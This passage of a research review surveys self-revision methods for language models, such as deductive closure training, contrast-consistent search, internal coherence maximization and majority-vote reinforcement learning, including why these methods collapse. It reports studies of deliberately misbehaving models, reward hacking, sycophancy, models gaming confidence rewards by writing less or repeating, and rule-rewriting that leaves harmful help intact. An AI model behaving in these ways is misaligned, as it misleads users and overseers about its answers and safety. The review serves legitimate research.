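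After 10 edits, a model edited by ordinary fine-tuning answered 0.7 percent of such questions correctly, and one edited with MEMIT answered 11.1 percent. A version of deductive closure training that first had the model recall related facts reached 41.7 percent. After 1,000 edits, the best version of deductive closure training reached only 15.4 percent, against 4.1 percent for fine-tuning and 0.6 percent for MEMIT.

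Deductive closure training also helped with the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". After ordinary training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, Llama 2 correctly named the child when given the parent in 2.2 percent of cases. The method raised this to 48.3 percent, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3 to 87.9 percent.

Many of these consequences were guesses. Given the statement that the basketball player Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, a sport popular in Finland, the model inferred that Billups was born there. Only about a third of the statements it generated for MQUAKE followed strictly from the edits, though most were plausible. The gains also depend on new facts from outside the model, so they don't count as self-revision. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the same procedure could train a model on falsehoods that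 are consistent with one another.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Models can also contradict themselves when they judge which of several texts is better. A model might prefer answer A to B with a probability of 90 percent, B to C with 80 percent, and C to A with 60 percent. *ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) treats the weakest preference in such a cycle as the mistake. It trains the model on the stronger ones, here A over B and B over C, and relies on this training to reverse the preference for C over A.

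This resembles theories of belief revision in which a person gives up the weakest belief first. It assumes that confident preferences are more reliable, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge nobody has validated.

They compared the method with training on the same number of preference pairs chosen at random or by confidence alone. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the share of film reviews that the models continued in a positive tone, as intended:

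| Training pairs | Safe, Llama 2 | Safe, Vicuna | Positive, Llama 2 | Positive, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 71.9% | 21.2% | 79.5% | 65.1% |
| Most confident | 86.0% | 21.4% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| ContraSolver | 90.0% | 21.7% | 87.2% | 72.1% |

Most of the improvement in three of the four columns came from training on random pairs or from choosing confident ones. ContraSolver adds between almost nothing and about 7 percentage points over training on the most confident pairs.

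The share of prompts with circular preferences also fell, for example from 30.6 to 18.9 percent for Vicuna on a set of safety prompts. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their view that resolving contradictions improves a model. But they don't report this share for the models trained on random or confident pairs. If circular preferences became just as rare in those models, something else must explain the extra gain.

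### The same answer to a reworded question

Some methods compare several answers instead of deriving consequences. Qiu and colleagues analyse the search for labels that predict one another well. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* trains models to prefer their most consistent answers. The simplest form of consistency fine-tuning trains a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question.

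Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, started with questions that had known correct answers. GPT-4 wrote four rewordings of each question, answered them, and shortened the answers. It then picked the best answer to each rewording from a list that included the correct one. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on the results, so the training used information from both the answer key and a stronger model.

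Human labellers checked how this affected the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy was 49.9 percent before training, 52.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.1 percent after fine-tuning with the reworded questions. The last step added 0.8 points, or three or four answers out of about 400.

The largest gain in consistency also came mostly from ordinary fine-tuning. Raj and colleagues used a separate classifier to score consistency by how far one answer to a question implied another. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, scored 0.216 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights raised this to 0.501, and adding the reworded questions raised it to 0.531. But fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

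Training data from GPT-4 improved Llama 3's consistency more than data Llama 3 produced itself. With a lighter form of fine-tuning, GPT-4's data raised the score from 0.216 to 0.270. When Llama 3 took over GPT-4's part in producing the data, the score reached only 0.225, even though the correct answers were still on the list. Llama 3's own data helped more on a larger and more varied set of questions, raising the score from 0.195 to 0.251, compared with 0.305 for GPT-4's.

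In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) pursue the same goal across languages. Their example is a model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia in English but Sydney in Swahili. Answering Sydney in both languages would also be consistent, so consistency alone doesn't favour the right answer.

### Making self-descriptions match behaviour

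Newer work applies consistency training to a model's descriptions of itself. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. The training data also stated that chance for 50 of the coins. For the other 50, the data contained only flips, and the model learned to imitate them but could not report how biased the coins were.

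The researchers then took 40 of the coins with unstated chances and rewarded the model for naming a chance that fitted its own simulated flips. They scored its answers against the true chances by *R*², which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. The score on these coins rose from −0.40 to 0.60. On the 10 remaining coins it reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had received the true chances of the 40 coins.

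The model became more accurate, even though the reward used only its own outputs. This worked because the researchers knew to trust the model's flips over its stated chances. The model had learned its flips from data about the coins, so moving the stated chances towards the flips also moved them towards the truth. Moving the flips towards the stated chances would have made the model equally consistent but probably less accurate.

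A second experiment compared a model's stated rules for handling sensitive requests with its actual responses, then used training to change one to fit the other. When training changed the rules to fit the responses, another model that read the rules could predict refusals 92 percent of the time, up from 36 percent. When training changed the responses to fit the rules, the failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 15.0 to 0.5 percent. Either change reduces the mismatch, but only changing the responses makes the model safer. Changing the rules can make a model consistent while it still helps with dangerous requests.

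Training a model to describe itself may change the behaviour it describes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found such changes after training models to predict their own behaviour. It therefore recommends comparing a trained model's predictions with its behaviour after training, because comparing them with its earlier behaviour overstates its self-knowledge.

### Consistent training of misbehaving models

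If a model already behaves badly, training it for consistency could make the bad behaviour more regular. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani tested seven methods on 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. An earlier version, *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, reports that consistency training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. But it increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

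The sycophancy result complicates the argument in Pres and colleagues' position paper. They describe sycophancy as inconsistency, because the model's answer changes with the user's opinion, and they propose training models to give the same answer whatever the user believes. This can work if the training compares prompts that express different opinions. But a model that always agrees with the user will pass every comparison if the prompts differ only in wording and express the same opinion.

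## Coherence used in place of correct labels

Some methods use agreement among a model's outputs or internal states to decide which answers are correct. They are meant for questions where people can't supply correct labels because they can't check the answers. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because the aim is to bring out what a model already knows without giving it any answers. If it worked reliably, it would support the direction premise in the argument for self-revision, since a model's own consistency would show which side of a conflict to keep.

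### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe on a model's activations without changing the model's weights. For each question, it builds a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No".

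The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then adjust the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term rewards consistency, because it is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by penalizing the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. The confidence term isn't enough by itself either, since a probe could satisfy it by giving both versions a probability of zero.

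The probe averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for probes trained on correct labels. But the loss stays the same if *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ swap places, so training doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which required a little information from the labels.

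Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that does not use consistency. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the two versions' activations. PCA reached 70.1 percent accuracy, almost as high as CCS. They concluded that truth is prominent in a model's activations. The result also suggests that the consistency term contributes little.

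### Other features that satisfy the loss

Herrmann and Levinstein had warned that truth is not the only property that obeys the rules of logic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that, for CCS, any yes-or-no property of the questions will do. Let *h* be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe that sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

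(*h* − *h*)² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible. It is perfectly consistent and confident, but it only reports whether the number of letters is even.

A related proof covers probes that are not fully certain. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to a contrast pair. Replacing each number with 1 minus itself gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency term doesn't change. The confidence term changes slightly, because the original loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this asymmetry, and reversing a probe's answers to any chosen questions then leaves the loss unchanged.

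The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. In one, probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

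Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic distraction, in which the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion, not the review's actual tone. The researchers note that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. In another test, the prompt never stated Alice's view of the text, but it explained that she disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies and did well on other topics.

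CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than their accuracy would predict, which again suggests that the consistency term has little effect. Adding more logical rules might exclude "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice's opinions, because a model that predicts text needs to represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be consistent. Andreas's network, which separated its types of author, is a small example of such a model.

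### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a different requirement: each label should be predictable from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels *yᵢ* for questions *xᵢ* with a high score on

*U* = α Σᵢ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labelled examples) − *I*,

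where P is the probability a pre-trained model gives to a label, *I* counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. Qiu and colleagues, whose coherence measure predicts each answer only from earlier ones, argue that the two measures are close for large sets of weakly related examples, where a model soon has enough context and further examples add little.

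Giving every example the same label is a trivial way to achieve mutual predictability. Counting contradictions guards against this. For example, two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be correct, and response A can't be both better and worse than response B.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. One claim in each pair must be true and the other false, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of these are easy to predict because they treat dishonesty the same way in both pairs, either as harmful or as harmless. The labelling that treats it as harmful scores higher only because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" means.

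Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so the search proceeds step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the conflicting pair and choose those with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

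The search can return to examples it has already labelled and correct them. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the finished labels. One task was to judge solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, and another was to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions. In the third, Alpaca, the model had to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of models trained on other labels, and with the best CCS probe:

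| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

The reference labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA are the correct answers. For Alpaca, each reference label is one human rater's judgement, while the test used the majority judgement of four raters. ICM also reached about 80 percent accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. This matched training on correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60 percent.

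ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which of two poems was better. A model has no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun, so no search through its own judgements could find that rule.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and these labels trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The assistant was then rewarded for scoring highly on that model, rather than for agreeing with itself. A different reward model rated the assistant about as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels were better in those two areas.

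When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. On two difficult sets of questions, it reached 66 percent, while most of the others scored close to chance.

### How much of the gain comes from coherence

Theory does not explain why ICM came so close to correct labels. Qiu and colleagues' accuracy bound is too loose, and *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves only that, under certain assumptions, a model improves steadily as its outputs become more consistent across equivalent inputs. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues looked for an explanation by testing parts of the method separately.

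Much of the gain came from showing the model what the task looked like. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Shrivastava and colleagues then added bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples for the next, and removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap without searching for the most coherent labels. Bootstrapping may still favour coherent labels indirectly, since the model predicts each new label from earlier ones.

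These results used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50 to 55 percent accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that the model can learn something new from a large set of correct labels but not from its own predictions.

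Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM's consistency check for TruthfulQA relied on the correct labels, because it required answers to the same question to share a label whenever their true labels matched. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest city that isn't a seat of national government. If the model labels one of them as wrong, the check forces it to label the others as wrong too. Some of the 90.9 percent result may therefore come from leaked labels.

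Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before it had labelled all 256 examples, and nobody could tell when to stop without correct labels.

### Distractions, unbalanced data and questions without an answer

All these tests used data with roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, a definite answer to every question and usually no strong distraction. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models, and used bootstrapped prompting as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute.

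To create distractions, Canavan and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and altered the prompt to single out one of them at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion did more harm because it is more salient to the model.

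LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, contains a naturally occurring distraction. Each statement is labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political label better than the correctness label. When the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, almost every method's answers still matched the political label better. The only exceptions were ensembles of many probes, built from PCA directions.

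Searching for coherent labels therefore seems to find whichever distinction is most salient to the model. Training has apparently made correctness salient for school mathematics, but less salient than politics for the statements in LIAR. Further training may change what is salient. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to follow instructions was more resistant to "Banana" and "Shed" than the same model without that training. A model that revises its own judgements could thus make them more coherent by making them more partisan, even if it is asked only about facts.

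Unbalanced data should be a particular problem for CCS because it removes the effect of the last word by subtracting the average of the "Yes" versions and the average of the "No" versions from their respective groups. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, which should cause the same problem, they did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

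To test how the methods handle questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements. A good method would score the solutions near the two extremes and the value judgements near the middle. The researchers measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics solutions. This share is 100 percent if every value judgement scores halfway between the extremes, and 50 percent if both kinds of statement have the same spread of scores. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60 percent, including some that were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones.

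A low share can have different causes. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), reports that some methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting eventually classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels follow a simple rule and are easy to predict from one another, but the political questions have no correct answers for them to match.

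Canavan and colleagues also tried combining up to 256 probes, in the hope that some tracked the truth, and adding easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger. They used these questions to train a probe or to weight the probes in an ensemble. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. For example, ensembles of PCA probes avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR but not a similar distraction in a set of news comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar contrast pairs and normalising each group separately. This brought no appreciable improvement in Canavan and colleagues' test with the professor's opinion.

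The researchers could detect these failures because they had the correct labels. Someone using the same methods on questions that people can't answer could judge the labels only by their coherence, and labels that tracked politics could be just as coherent as labels that tracked the truth.

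## Agreement with oneself used as a reward

Internal coherence maximization looks for labels that fit together across many questions. A simpler signal is agreement among a model's answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning can use this agreement as an intrinsic reward, computed only from the model's own outputs. Training then changes the weights so that the model disagrees with itself less. This counts as self-revision because the model receives no new outside evidence. The disagreement may reflect ignorance as well as conflicting knowledge.

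### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without their answers. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Treat the most common final answer as correct.
3. Give a sample a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Change the weights to make the rewarded samples more probable.

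The next round uses the updated model, so the majority answer can change. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Accuracy rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on the easier MATH-500 but fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent, on a set of graduate-level science questions.

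A wrong majority vote does less harm than one might expect, because most of the rewards can still be right. Suppose the right answer is 5, and ten samples contain two 7s, one 5 and seven other wrong answers, all different. The 7s win the vote and are wrongly rewarded, while the 5 wrongly gets nothing. The other seven samples correctly get nothing, so 70 percent of the rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the untrained model's majority answer was right only 37 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the rewards were right. That figure is weak evidence for the method. Only about 13 percent of the model's answers were correct, so a program that never gave a reward would have been right about 87 percent of the time and taught the model nothing.

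Other methods drop the vote and reward confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities the model gives to the words it writes.

### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority-vote training does to a single question. They assume that each round maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the majority answer has probability *p*, the best possible model for that round gives it

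*p*\* = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

With β = 1, an answer at 40 percent moves to 64 percent. If the next round starts from there and also reaches its optimum, the answer moves to 83 percent. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. If it is right, accuracy on this question doubles in two rounds. If the right answer was instead a minority answer at 35 percent, it falls to about 10 percent.

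Actual training takes only a small step towards the optimum in each round. He and colleagues proved that the probability of the majority answer still converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes.
- Every update makes it more probable.

The proof strengthens the second assumption by requiring each update to cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Otherwise the probability could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off at, say, 70 percent. If every round reaches its optimum, the remaining distance to 1 is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is about 0.37 for β = 1.

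He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer to each problem never changed. It started with 7 to 15 percent of the samples and had at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. Ordinary runs use far fewer samples, often eight, so chance could decide a close vote. The researchers extend the argument less formally to most confidence rewards.

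The theorem treats each question separately. If it held for every question in a test, the model would end up always giving its original majority answers, and its accuracy would settle at the accuracy of those answers. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that Zuo and colleagues' trained model did better than the original majority vote, which was right on 66.4 percent of MATH-500. Other models fell far below the accuracy of their original majority vote. Explaining either result requires considering how training on one question changes the answers to others.

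### Accuracy rises, then falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. They compared majority-vote rewards with rewards based on the true answers. At first the two led to about the same accuracy on three other tests, with voting sometimes ahead. Then accuracy under voting fell while the voting reward kept rising.

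Tuning changed the timing of the collapse but almost never prevented it. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. Collapse therefore came sooner when more samples made the vote count more reliable. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

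Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had seen the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two easier training sets, training on majority votes matched the best results of training on true answers. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then dropped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Those answers earn the maximum reward because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. The collapse also breaks the theorem's first assumption, since the majority answer to most questions must have changed.

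He and colleagues compared voting with four confidence rewards, which failed in different ways:

| Reward | What scores highly | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all the words written | Very short answers |
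| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the words written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word | Repetition |

The last three follow from arithmetic. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten words but 0.00003 for a hundred, so a model can raise its reward by writing less. Using the geometric mean instead removes this penalty on length but lets the model raise its reward by padding. Ten words at 0.8 have a mean of 0.8, and adding 90 repeated words at 0.99 raises it to 0.97.

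Across seven models, those that collapsed later under voting tended to gain more from training on true answers. For this reason, He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a test of which models are worth training, one that takes little compute and, they say, needs no correct answers. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 percent of the rewards match the true ones, and measuring that requires the correct answers.

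### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual questions, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-weight model separately on each of 25 problems, 100 times over, using the trajectory-level entropy reward rather than the vote. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it had started with.

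In the two runs that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct from early on, even though the answer the model produced by choosing the most probable word at each step was wrong. Training brought that answer into agreement with the highest-reward sample.

### Gains from wrong answers

The same researchers then trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. These were the same two that direct training had corrected, so the model may have been close to solving them anyway.

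A broader test used 32 problems chosen because the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40 percent of the votes. After 100 steps, every label was wrong and the model's answers agreed with each other almost completely, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition test still improved. A 2025 study by Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the correct answer format. A model could learn the format from wrong answers too.

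Wilson and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how gradients add up. Each training step combines gradients from many questions, and a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. Suppose 100 questions each push the weights one unit in a shared, useful direction, and 30 wrong labels each add an error of three units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and total about 3√30, or 16 units, compared with 100 useful units. If they all point the same way, they total 90.

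Wilson and colleagues found that the errors looked unrelated in the models they measured. They split the questions into halves and compared the resulting updates. For a model with 4 billion weights, the cosine was 0.606 between two updates based on true answers and 0.600 between a voting update and a true-answer update. On 76 questions with a wrong majority answer, the voting update for the whole batch still made correct answers more likely in 82 percent of cases.

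Flipping up to 30 percent of the true rewards at random didn't change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share according to a single rule did. Similarly, Krestnikov found that models trained from scratch could favour the truth over random errors but not over one consistent false rule.

Wilson and colleagues' comparison excludes questions where all 16 samples are wrong, because the true reward is then the same for each sample and gives no direction to compare with. These questions are unfavourable to voting, which can still reward a wrong answer there. The close match also holds only for single steps, and the model trained on true answers still performed better at the end of training.

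### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues found that voting was safe on small training sets. They trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Training did not collapse on subsets of 32 or 128 problems, but it consistently collapsed on those of 512 or more. Training on a 40-problem competition test was also stable, and it improved accuracy on both that test and another. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original model as the one trained on 32.

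Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the threshold as a race. Some weights affect one question, while others push all answers the same way, such as a general preference for a particular number. With *N* questions, each receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, so the model takes longer to settle on separate answers. The shared weights receive the signal from every question, and any slight imbalance in them keeps growing until the model has settled. In a simplified model with two possible answers, collapse begins at about

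*N* = ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*)

questions, where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, λ is how strongly the shared weights affect each question, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. Halving λ therefore roughly quadruples the number of questions the model can train on safely.

In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 536 questions, and the majority answer was right on 80 percent of the questions at the start. Accuracy stayed near that level below the threshold, but above it the reward rose to almost 1 and accuracy fell to 50 percent, because every question ended up with the same answer.

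Ding also trained a small transformer to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and putting that direction back made it collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula was a poor guide to individual networks, since one that was safe by its measure collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so 128 problems may not be a safe number for other models or training sets.

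### Attempts to prevent collapse

To stop the transformer from giving every question the same answer, Ding rewarded variety across questions. The answers stayed balanced, but they followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

Shafayat and colleagues had more success with three other remedies. They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with correct answers for 1 percent of the problems. They also kept the original model's majority answers fixed, which made training much more stable at similar accuracy. Lastly, they trained only on the one-third of problems where the original vote was most decisive. This delayed collapse through three passes and brought accuracy close to what training on the whole set with true answers achieved. This result fits Ding's theory that a model that starts out confident is less prone to collapse.

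Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, kept a reward for common answers but blocked updates on the words of the final answer. Training could then change only the reasoning before it and the formatting around it, so the model could no longer raise its reward by directly making one number more probable. The reward was the share of answers that agreed with a sample, including extra short answers that the model gave after comparing pairs of its solutions. Training was stable, and average scores on nine tests came close to those from true answers:

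| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Ye and colleagues' method | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

If a voting run later collapsed, its score comes from its best point in training, so the method's advantage over voting would be larger at the end of training.

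Another approach makes it harder for an answer to win the vote. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Self-Harmony, which gives the model each question in two wordings and chooses the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. An answer with 60 percent of the votes in one wording and 10 percent in the other scores 17 percent, so it loses to an answer with 40 percent in both. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong.

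All these methods still depend on what the model already tends to answer. A misconception that was the most common answer by a wide margin, however the question was worded, would pass both tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that stabilisers with no outside signal delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

### Checks from outside

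A small amount of outside checking helps much more. *Checking the Checkers* describes a system that accepted a majority answer only if it passed a check in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The system averaged 35.40 percent over nine tests, compared with 35.56 percent for training on true answers. In another case, providing correct answers for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.

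He and colleagues argue that such rewards avoid the ceiling on intrinsic ones because a proof checker's verdict or a program's test results don't depend on the model's own judgment. Their own experiment, which is less clear-cut, used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 3, 5 and 8 (3 × 8 − 5). Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so they had the model check its own solutions and rewarded it for those it accepted. Accuracy rose well above the level reached with a confidence reward. The rewards became less reliable around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but their reliability then partly recovered.

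The reward was intrinsic in the sense used here because the judgement came from the model, although the researchers class it as external. Training with this reward worked because the model was better at checking than at solving. Even on simple arithmetic, the base model with 1.7 billion weights succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

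*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for many tasks, the available tools can often reject an obvious failure but can't confirm that an answer is correct. A tool might reject a birthplace that doesn't exist, but it would accept both Oslo and Turin for the same person.
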